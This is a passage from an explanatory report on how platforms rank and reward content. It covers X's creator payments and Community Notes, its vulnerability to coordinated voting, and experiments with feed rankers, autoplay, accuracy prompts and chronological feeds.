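Creators have a stronger reason than most users to care about audience size. In the two-video example, a platform that gave creators half its revenue would pay A's maker $1,000 per million showings and B's maker $750, even though B satisfied more viewers. Paying creators by views or minutes gives them the same incentive the platform has.

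Under X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, which replaced an earlier scheme in September 2026, a creator earns money when a paying user sees at least half of a post in the home feed, with each user counted once per post. According to The Desk's *X.com to revamp revenue-sharing program for content creators* (2026), photographers and video makers had complained about large accounts making money from copied material, which the new program excludes.

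The program also refuses to pay for misleading content or for any post with a helpful note. Elon Musk introduced the rule about notes in October 2023, saying that the idea was "to maximize the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism", as Fortune (2023) reported. Whether it does so depends on how many false posts get notes. Suppose a false post attracts m times as many paying viewers as an accurate one and has a chance n of losing all its pay to a note. It still earns more on average if

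m × (1 − n) > 1

If 9% of false posts get notes, a false post needs 10% more viewers than an accurate one to pay better. If it attracts twice as many, half of such posts would need notes to remove the advantage. X can also expel creators who make false statements, which is a much larger loss for someone who depends on the income.

A delay in correcting a post matters less for its author's pay than for its spread. A note that appears after 26 hours misses most of the post's audience but may still arrive before X's next payout, since X pays every two weeks. X also stops changing a note's status two weeks after it is written. If a platform held back a disputed post's earnings until the note's status was final, even a late correction would cost the author money.

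There is little sign so far that notes change what authors post. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. They compared authors whose posts displayed a note with authors whose posts had only a proposed one. After a first note, the number of posts changed by −0.1% (95% margin of about ±2.7 points), and misleading posts didn't fall either.

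The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material went on to post 10.2% more. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but this increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that users tend to post less after receiving notes. Chuai and colleagues' result is probably the better guide, because their study was large and had a matched comparison group.

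The researchers' data run from October 2022 to June 2024, so Musk's pay rule took effect a little over halfway through. They detected no difference between how authors responded to notes earlier and later in the period. But this is a weak test of the rule, because they didn't separate the creators X was paying from everyone else.

### Organized voting against notes

Attaching money to notes gives people more reason to interfere with them, and some already do. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an account called Shadow of Ezra posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to vote the note down, and about a day later the note had lost that status. The reporters found at least twenty other cases of this channel or a related one urging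 subscribers to vote on notes.

Bridging protects better against publishing bad notes than against losing good ones. A group needs support from people with different viewpoints to get a bad note published, but it can block a good one just by making one side appear to object. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Laprevotte, 2025) shows in simulations that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters can suppress the notes they target.

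Laprevotte's proposed rule would make notes harder for one account to suppress but easier for a coordinated group to get published. In tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's system but only 5.6% under the new rule. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. If a note can cancel someone's pay, people can use false notes to attack competitors, so a platform might reasonably set a higher standard for withholding money than for displaying a note.

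### Political bias

Contributors' politics affect which posts they write notes on and how they rate other people's notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites research showing that they are more likely to write critical notes on posts from the other political side and to rate that side's notes as unhelpful. Bridging corrects for some of the bias in ratings, but it can't make up for notes that were never written. If one side has more active writers, the other side's mistakes will get more attention.

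Bridging also measures agreement, which is different from accuracy. If one party's supporters strongly believe a false claim, an accurate correction may get helpful ratings only from the other party, like the one-sided note in the example, and end up with a note term of 0. The readers who most need the correction can then prevent everyone from seeing it. Professional fact-checkers don't have this problem, but many people distrust them. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favored one side. By comparison, nearly half of Republicans and nearly 80% of Democrats in Twitter's own survey found the algorithm's chosen notes helpful.

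The single viewpoint scale also causes problems where politics doesn't divide neatly into left and right. The Oversight Board warns that in a country split by religion, language and ethnicity, groups that usually disagree might all approve a note that misrepresents a minority. The formula would treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Meta could test for this by checking whether members of the minority rate such notes very differently from everyone else.

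### Claims that nobody can check quickly

Many claims are hard to judge in the hours when they spread fastest. Early reports from a battlefield may be impossible to confirm, so crowds have no evidence to agree on yet. A new medical claim may need an expert to assess it. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that bridging might work well mainly on trivial topics, though they had seen good notes on contentious ones. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, told the Oversight Board that notes tend to appear on low-stakes content, while polarizing, fast-moving falsehoods often go unanswered.

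Platforms can enforce some rules without judging whether a post is true. Since March 2026, X has suspended creators from its pay program for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying that they used AI, and it bans them from further payments if they do it again. X still has to detect that a video is AI-generated, but it doesn't have to establish what happened in the battle.

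For other unchecked claims, a platform can fall back on the source's record. It could limit an account's reach and hold its earnings if it has a history of corrections, until raters have considered its latest post. This would sometimes delay a true report from an unreliable account, so the platform should restore the reach and release the money if the report proves accurate. The author would still lose the audience that had moved on, which is a serious drawback when an obscure account is first with important news.

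## Testing a new ranking: effects and cost

A feed can be full of well-sourced posts and corrected claims without making its users any better informed. To test whether a new ranking informs them better, a platform or research team changes the ranking for some people, leaves it alone for others, and later compares the two groups. If people are assigned to the groups at random, a difference too large to be random noise must come from the ranking. The comparison also shows how much watch time is lost under the new ranking.

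### Why a two-week test can mislead

Platforms are best placed to run these experiments. They can change feeds on phones as well as computers, draw on every post they host, and measure ad revenue as well as time spent. But several of the company tests described earlier lasted about two weeks, and it takes longer than that to see the benefit of a change that keeps users from leaving the platform.

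Suppose a new ranking removes some clickbait. Each user immediately watches 2% less, but the share of users who quit each month falls from 5% to 4.5%. After t months, total watch time as a fraction of what the old ranking would have produced is

0.98 × (0.955 / 0.95)ᵗ

| Time since the change | Total watch time compared with the old ranking |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | −1.7% |
| Three months | −0.4% |
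| Four months | +0.1% |
| One year | +4.4% |

A company that decided after two weeks would reject a ranking that pulls ahead within four months.

A company can avoid this mistake with a holdout experiment, in which it withholds a change from a random group of users for months to measure the long-run effect. In long comparisons like this, Facebook and YouTube found that demoting low-quality material reduced activity at first but eventually raised it.

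Holdouts can also give misleading results. If the old ranking drives away the users who like it least, a survey of those who remain will make it look better than it is. To avoid this, the company has to count everyone it originally assigned, including people who left. The company also decides whether to publish the result, unless outside auditors can demand it.

Outside researchers have occasionally worked with a platform. During the 2020 US election, for example, Nyhan and colleagues cut by about a third the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). These users saw less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. The estimates were precise, so the experiment probably didn't miss a large effect.

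### How many people a test needs

The earlier estimate of 6,300 people per group, for an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, came from a standard formula. Let d be the true effect in standard deviations and n the number of people in each of two groups. The difference between the groups' averages then has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times that error. Solving for n gives

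n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 400 people per group, which many university departments could manage. Detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 17,800 per group, so testing five new rankings against a control group would take about 107,000 people.

Researchers need fewer participants if they ask everyone the same questions before the change. Someone who dislikes the other party in September will probably still dislike it in January, and subtracting the first answer from the second removes that stable difference between people. If the correlation between the two answers is ρ, subtraction multiplies the required number of participants by 2(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 3,600 people per group. With a correlation of 0.5, subtraction doesn't reduce the number, and below 0.5 it increases it. So baseline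 data help more with stable attitudes than with things like knowledge of last week's news.

### Reordering X from the browser

Researchers can also experiment on real feeds without a platform's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to do it with a browser extension. When a user opens the site, the extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, scores them with a model, and displays them in a new order. It can also delete or insert posts. But it normally works only with posts the platform has already selected, and it can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

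*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the team used this method on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts with at least four of these signs, which made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the change.

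The 1,256 participants took part in one of two experiments, each with its own control group. After three days of normal use, the extension either moved flagged posts down the feed or added more of them for a week. Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
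| 95% range for warmth | +0.15 to +4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using X (0 to 100) | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

Both ranges for warmth come close to zero, so either true effect could be tiny. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effects on anger and sadness were detectable in questions placed in the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment.

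The 2024 paper found no significant change in engagement, but its experiment was too small to rule out a drop that would matter to a company. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Their repost rate was therefore 38% lower than the control group's, and their like rate 16% lower.

Piccardi and colleagues published the final version in *Science* in November 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the group that saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but engaged with the posts they saw at a slightly higher rate. The drop in time and likes makes it harder to argue that X would lose nothing from the change.

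A week is also too short to show whether warmer feelings last. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, a summary from the journal's publisher, Beckwith says this remains unknown. Beckwith also quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who caution that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

### Five rankings on three platforms for six months

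Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report a much longer test. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankers to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of randomly chosen participants, while a control group kept the platforms' own order. The sample was 9,386 American adults. The rankers worked as follows:

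- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned, among other qualities.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
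- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets, up to 15% of what a person saw each day.

The first two used "bridging" more loosely than Community Notes does, since they scored the wording of a post and not whether opponents had both rated it well. The second ranker's formula was

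score = B − ½P − ½T

where B is the average of the positive qualities, P covers manipulative or divisive rhetoric and T covers abuse. Suppose a calm post scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on these, and a moving but furious one scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. The first ranker would put the furious post on top because 0.7 is more than 0.6. The second would give it 0, compared with 0.45 for the calm one.

Recruiting enough participants was hard. The team screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, many soon removed it, and only 3,739 completed the final survey in January 2025. The groups dropped out at similar rates, so the losses probably didn't bias the comparison, but they left the researchers with less data than planned.

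Their main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. They measured it with an index that also covered how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The table shows changes relative to the control group in standard deviations, with statistically significant ones in bold.

| Ranker | Affective polarization | Reported experience | News knowledge |
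|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | −0.028 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | −0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.089 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | −0.024 |

Together, the rankers reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, though this change is not statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues equate it with reversing two and a half years of rising polarization, which is true at the recent rate of 0.6 degrees a year but makes a small change sound large.

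About half of the 1.5-degree fall came from people feeling cooler toward their own side, and half from feeling warmer toward opponents. Stray and colleagues compare it with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that earlier figure covers only warmth toward opponents, so the two aren't equivalent.

The evidence for an overall effect is fairly good, though not overwhelming, because all five estimates are in the same direction and the researchers had committed in advance to combining them. The standard error was 0.012, so if the true effect is exactly 0.027, an experiment like this would find a significant result only about six times in ten. For a single ranker, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.05 or larger. All five estimates are smaller than that, so the table can't show which ranker is best. Diverse Approval may have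 done poorly because the idea is weak, because the language model's predictions of what each party would value were wrong (the team didn't systematically check them), or by chance.

By the final survey, participants had used the new rankings for three to four months, long enough for any novelty to wear off. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that users take about three months to adjust to a changed algorithm.

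### Users liked the new feeds slightly less

The researchers also asked people whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had an experience that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. These answers are closer to considered judgment than anything else in the experiment, and they got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations.

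Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of this. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post announcing the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, gives two possible reasons. The team could not test the rankers on users and improve them first, and more news about the other side may be depressing. Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts people might have wanted to see and replaced them with posts from accounts they didn't follow.

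Add News had the largest estimated fall in polarization and the largest fall in users' reported experience. A platform would probably drop it if it rewarded only users' opinion of the feed, but would keep it if it rewarded only lower polarization. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like a better compromise, since it reduced polarization by nearly as much without a clear decline in experience. But when you pick the most promising of five results afterward, it can easily look good by chance, so this one would need to be tested again.

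### More news without more knowledge

To measure news knowledge, each survey showed people five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to be false, and asked which events had happened. None of the rankers improved scores, not even Add News. The 95% range for its effect runs from a loss of 0.22 standard deviations to a gain of 0.04, so a large improvement is unlikely but some harm is possible.

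One explanation is that people saw very little of the added news. Participants spent about 8.4 minutes a day on the three platforms on their computers. If 15% of that went to inserted posts, they got about 75 seconds of extra news a day. The software also matched the news to each person's past viewing, so a football fan could have received football stories, while the test covered politics. The tested headlines came from the top stories on Google News, which people could have learned about from television or friends.

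A five-question test is also imprecise. The standard error for knowledge was nearly four times as large as the one for polarization. This fits the earlier point about baseline data, since each survey used new headlines and a person's earlier score did not predict the later one well.

Across all five rankers, knowledge fell by a statistically significant 0.147 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats and rose slightly, but not significantly, among Democrats. The researchers compared subgroups on three traits and eight survey outcomes, so a few such results would appear by chance. Still, a platform planning to add news for everyone should check whether the change raises knowledge among one party's supporters and lowers it among the other's.

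These results mean a company can't assume that adding reliable news has improved its users' judgment. A fall in polarization doesn't show this either, because people can feel warmer toward their opponents without knowing more about what happened in Congress. To find out, the company has to test users' beliefs with a better test than one that uses five headlines.

### Mistaken beliefs about other users

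People also hold beliefs about each other, and a feed may affect these more directly than it affects knowledge of the news. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues studied this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which the team published in *Nature* in 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans received one of three feeds at random:

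- The engagement feed favored posts likely to get a reaction, as the team believes the major platforms do.
- The chronological feed served as the control.
- The "diversified extremity" feed reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users.

After the election, the engagement feed showed 57.3% more political posts than the chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). People using the engagement feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the other party. They may have done so because a few angry accounts filled the feed and seemed typical.

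Users of the engagement feed also misjudged how acceptable their network found toxic posts, though the two university accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant than it was. Kellogg's version fits better with Brady's explanation that toxic posts attract arguments, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. In both accounts, the diversified feed made these perceptions more accurate than the engagement feed did.

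This is some evidence that a ranking can improve users' judgment, at least for beliefs about other users. After the election, people with the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. However, Bluesky's users lean left. The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much X or Facebook distorts its users' perceptions.

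It is unclear what caused the improvement, because two accounts of the algorithm differ. Kellogg Insight says that it only reduced the prominence of overrepresented accounts and made no decisions about content. Northwestern says that it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If Northwestern is right, the algorithm was designed to reduce toxicity, so the reduction tells us little about what happens when a platform only limits overrepresented accounts.

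### Whether better rankings cost engagement

Stray and colleagues conclude that less polarizing feeds don't necessarily conflict with a business that depends on engagement. Their evidence is the change in active time, in minutes a day per person:

| Ranker | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
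| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | −0.14 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.38 | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five, as published | −0.37 | −0.20 | +0.32 |
| Simple average of the five | −0.29 | −0.12 | +0.13 |

Participants spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook on their computers, so a loss of 0.37 minutes is about 7%, which an ad-funded company would take seriously. Across all three platforms, the published loss is 0.19 minutes, or about 2%, with a 95% range from a loss of nearly 5% to a very slight gain.

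The gain on X is the most surprising figure because it suggests that outsiders' ranking held attention better than X's own algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that X's algorithm raises engagement compared with a chronological feed, but a chronological feed is easy to outperform.

There are two reasons to doubt the size of that gain. The first is that the published totals for all five rankers may describe only the two Uprank Bridging rankers. The supplement gives eight time and engagement results for the five rankers together, and all eight match the results for those two alone to within 0.001, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The simple average in the last row suggests a much smaller gain on X.

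Chance differences between the groups at the start may also have contributed. Before the change, people assigned to the new rankings spent about 14% less time on X than the control group and about 10% more on Facebook. Such differences tend to shrink over time, which would make the treated group appear to gain time on X and lose time on Facebook even if the rankings had no effect. This can't explain the fall on Reddit, where the treated group started slightly lower. The researchers say they don't know why the platforms differed.

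The experiment also covered only computers, while people do most of their social media browsing on phones. Someone who tired of the new Facebook feed on a laptop could have switched to the unchanged app on a phone, and the extension would have recorded lost time even though the person was still using Facebook. But a new ranking that applied to phones too would reach people for many more minutes a day, which could increase both its benefits and its costs.

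The participants were also unusual. They had agreed to let researchers record their feeds, did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and leaned Democratic. People who most enjoy political fights may have been less likely to sign up, and they might be the first to leave a calmer feed.

Creators had no reason to change what they posted, because a few thousand altered feeds hardly affect anyone's audience. Stray and colleagues expect creators to make more constructive posts if a whole platform rewards such posts, which would increase the benefit. But creators might also learn to score well on the classifier without being more constructive. The team had to drop a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected length. If a platform had used it, people could have risen in the ranking just by writing longer comments.

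None of these experiments reported ad revenue. Minutes are only a rough guide to it, since many advertisers avoid borderline material and may pay more to appear beside calmer posts. If Facebook lost 7% of its minutes but earned about 7.5% more from each remaining minute, it would break even. It could also lose more than 7% of its ad revenue if the lost minutes were its most valuable. A company could measure the effect on revenue in a holdout experiment.

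## Interface features that may reduce use

A platform can also change its interface without changing how it ranks posts, for example by making viewers press a button before the next video starts. Such changes usually aim to reduce the time people spend, which doesn't necessarily leave them better informed. In an experiment described in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024), people who deactivated Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election felt better but knew less about politics.

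*Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers common design features, the psychology behind them and the research on policies to restrain them, including gaps and points of debate. The evidence varies greatly by feature.

### Turning off autoplay

When a Netflix episode nears its end, the service starts the next one after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. With autoplay off, the viewer has to press a button to start the next episode.

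*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports an experiment with 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week. Half turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days and half kept it on. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, so the results don't depend on participants' memory.

| Measure | Usual level | Effect of turning autoplay off |
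|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | −21.0 minutes |
| Length of a session | 56 minutes | −17.6 minutes |
| Gap between videos in a session | About 1 minute | +24.4 seconds |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No detectable change |

An extra 24 seconds between episodes seems to have ended many sessions early. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix. The group without autoplay increased its viewing by less, so the first figure doesn't mean that people cut their usual viewing by 40%. With only 38 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

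Netflix's records don't show whether a viewer was awake. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, so some of the lost minutes may have been from episodes that would have played while they slept.

It is less clear whether people were better off. Before the study, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% disagreed when asked if they liked content to play automatically, even though they all had autoplay on. Afterward, about half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant didn't want to get out of a comfortable bed to find the remote. Another pressed the button for the third time and noticed that this was the third episode.

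In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, autoplay would raise the chance that one item tempts the user straight into the next. Turning it off should then remove viewing that the user would regret, but it could also cut short viewing that the user was enjoying. The two effects can't be told apart by watch time alone.

### Infinite scroll and time limits

Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, so the user never reaches an obvious place to stop. In Euronews' *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (2026), Natasha Schull of New York University compares social media to slot machines because both give unpredictable rewards. In an Austrian research project, Wiesboeck, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications are associated with compulsive use.

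An association can't show how much less people would scroll if the feed ended, because people who struggle to stop may be drawn to apps with these features. The features also usually appear together, so their effects are hard to separate. The Netflix study left the effect of infinite scroll to future work. A platform could easily measure it by giving a random group of users a "show more" button after every thirty posts and comparing their time spent, return visits and survey answers with those of other users.

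Time limits and break reminders interrupt the user after a set number of minutes. They should help people who have lost track of time more than people who know how late it is and keep watching anyway. The European Commission, which investigated TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, said that users could simply dismiss TikTok's time manager. The Commission's suggested remedies included disabling infinite scroll and adding screen-time breaks, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Commission finds TikTok contravened Digital Services Act*. The campaign group People vs Big Tech similarly complained that children can easily dismiss TikTok's time limit for minors, and that the limit applies only to users TikTok identifies as children.

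Neither criticism of the design includes an estimate of how many minutes a limit saves. Suppose a teenager reaches a 60-minute limit every day, would otherwise watch for another 40 minutes, and dismisses the reminder nine times out of ten. The reminder then saves an average of four minutes a day. A lock that the teenager couldn't dismiss would save all 40 minutes on that app, but the teenager might spend them on another one.

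### Slowing down sharing

A platform can also interrupt people just before they share something. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) tested asking people whether a headline was accurate and asking them to give reasons for their answer. Asking for reasons reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by 27% and true ones by 14%. Asking about accuracy also reduced sharing, but the difference in its effect on false and true headlines was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

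The second question stops true shares as well as false ones, and the balance depends on how common falsehoods are. If people would have shared 50 true headlines and 50 false ones, asking for reasons stops 7 true shares and 13.5 false ones. If they would have shared 95 true and 5 false, it stops about 13 true shares and 1.4 false ones, or roughly ten true shares for every false one. On an ordinary feed, a platform would do better to ask only about posts it already has some reason to doubt.

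Neither question improves a person's knowledge of the subject, though writing down a reason may reveal that there isn't a good one. A plain pause, or a prompt to open an article before reposting it, also adds effort but doesn't ask people whether the claim is true, so these percentages may not apply to either.

### Accuracy prompts in surveys

Accuracy prompts remind people to consider whether content is true, without asking about the post they are about to share. A typical prompt has them judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline. The theory is that people can often tell true from false and prefer to share what is true, but don't think about accuracy while scrolling.

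Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group ran from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. The prompts lowered average willingness to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drop of about 10%. Willingness to share true headlines did not change significantly (0.396 to 0.404). Pennycook and Rand describe this as a 72% improvement in "sharing discernment", the gap between true and false headlines, but the percentage is large mainly because the gap was small to begin with.

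Pooling every experiment, including unpublished ones, protects against reporting only the successes, but one group ran them all. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*, an outside team (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) found no effect with 701 people, then a small one after adding 882 more.

Sharing discernment also differs from the discernment defined earlier, which concerns belief. A prompt may stop someone from passing on a claim they already doubt, but it gives no new information to someone who believes it. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* cautions that nobody knows how well prompts work on "super-spreaders", who share very large amounts of misinformation, because these people may not appear in surveys.

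### How long a prompt lasts

In the pooled surveys, the effect didn't fade significantly from one headline to the next, but surveys last only minutes. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024) tested prompts on real platforms in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*. A team at Meta randomly assigned 33 million Facebook users either to see ordinary ads or to have an average of 3.2 ads replaced by accuracy prompts over three weeks.

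Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the first prompt reduced the share who did so again within the next hour by 2.6%. Based on the reported figures, that is a drop from about 219 people in every 10,000 to about 213. The number of other posts they shared didn't change significantly. Over the full three weeks, Lin and colleagues detected no effect on whether people shared misinformation.

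More frequent prompts did better on Twitter. The team's academic researchers showed users about three prompts a day for at least eight days, rotating among 50 videos so that people wouldn't learn to ignore them. Active users who had previously shared low-quality content became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share it again. The researchers rated posts by the reliability of the linked website, so a true story from an unreliable site counted as low quality.

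A platform should therefore expect a few percent less misinformation from people who tend to share it, and only while the prompts continue. Prompts cost little money and don't require the company to decide what is true, so even this small reduction may be worthwhile. But a company that ran one campaign a year could advertise its concern for accuracy without changing what people shared very much.

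### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one is a much bigger change. It is also a simple way to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, a record of the user's behavior and interests. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (*Science*, 2023), by a team under Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, reports the largest test. Consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election.

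In this experiment, which the first section described, time on Facebook fell by about a fifth. The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Some of the time went to competitors, with chronological-feed participants spending 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

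On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8% and showed people more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose from about 2.6% of the feed to 4.4%, probably because Facebook's usual ranking had been pushing such sources down. None of these changes measurably affected polarization or political knowledge.

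A second experiment from the same project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 31%, but political news fell by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. Polarization didn't change significantly. A company that measured only exposure to untrustworthy sources would have considered the change a success.

Like the browser experiments in the previous section, these tests couldn't capture how ranking changes what people post, as Milli and colleagues point out.

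Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative, because users like it less and see more untrustworthy material. That is a fair objection to the simplest kind of feed without profiling, but it doesn't apply to all of them. A platform could instead rank posts by the quality of their source, in the same order for everyone.

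### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment only tested switching the algorithm off. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X that also tested switching it on. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed. The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, on people who changed feeds compared with similar people who kept the same feed.

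| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, from survey answers | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | No detectable change | No detectable change |

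Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back. The second result isn't due to a small sample, because about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Participants who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. After the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who has used the algorithm for years has already made such choices about whom to follow, and a chronological feed shows posts from the same accounts in a different order.

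This would also explain why Meta's experiment found no effect on attitudes. Another possibility is that people who had made the effort to choose the chronological feed respond differently to political posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

How a chronological feed changes content also depends on the platform. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more political posts than the ranked feed. On X it contained slightly fewer, and 27% of its posts came from news outlets, compared with 11% in the algorithmic feed. The chronological option is more useful on X for showing people professional news. But Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions, not knowledge, so their results can't show which feed left people better informed.

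### A simulation of Italian Twitter

Experiments on individuals can't reveal whether a change would bring separate audiences together. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), of Sony's research laboratory in Paris, tried to estimate this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. They modeled how Twitter users retweeted Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. The expected number of times user u retweets account l in a month is

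retweets(u, l) = ν(u) × q(u, l) × p(u, l)

where ν is the number of posts the user sees, q is the share of them that come from the account, and p is the chance that the user retweets one. If someone sees 200 posts, 5% of them from one newspaper, and retweets a tenth of those, the model expects one retweet. Ranking changes q, and persuasion changes p.

The researchers fitted the model to each month's data and then altered it to represent three measures. They lowered p for unreliable accounts to represent prebunking, which uses short videos to teach people common manipulation tricks. They represented accuracy prompts by lowering p for the same accounts by about 10%, the figure from Pennycook and Rand's surveys. For the chronological feed, they changed q so that users saw only accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts posted.

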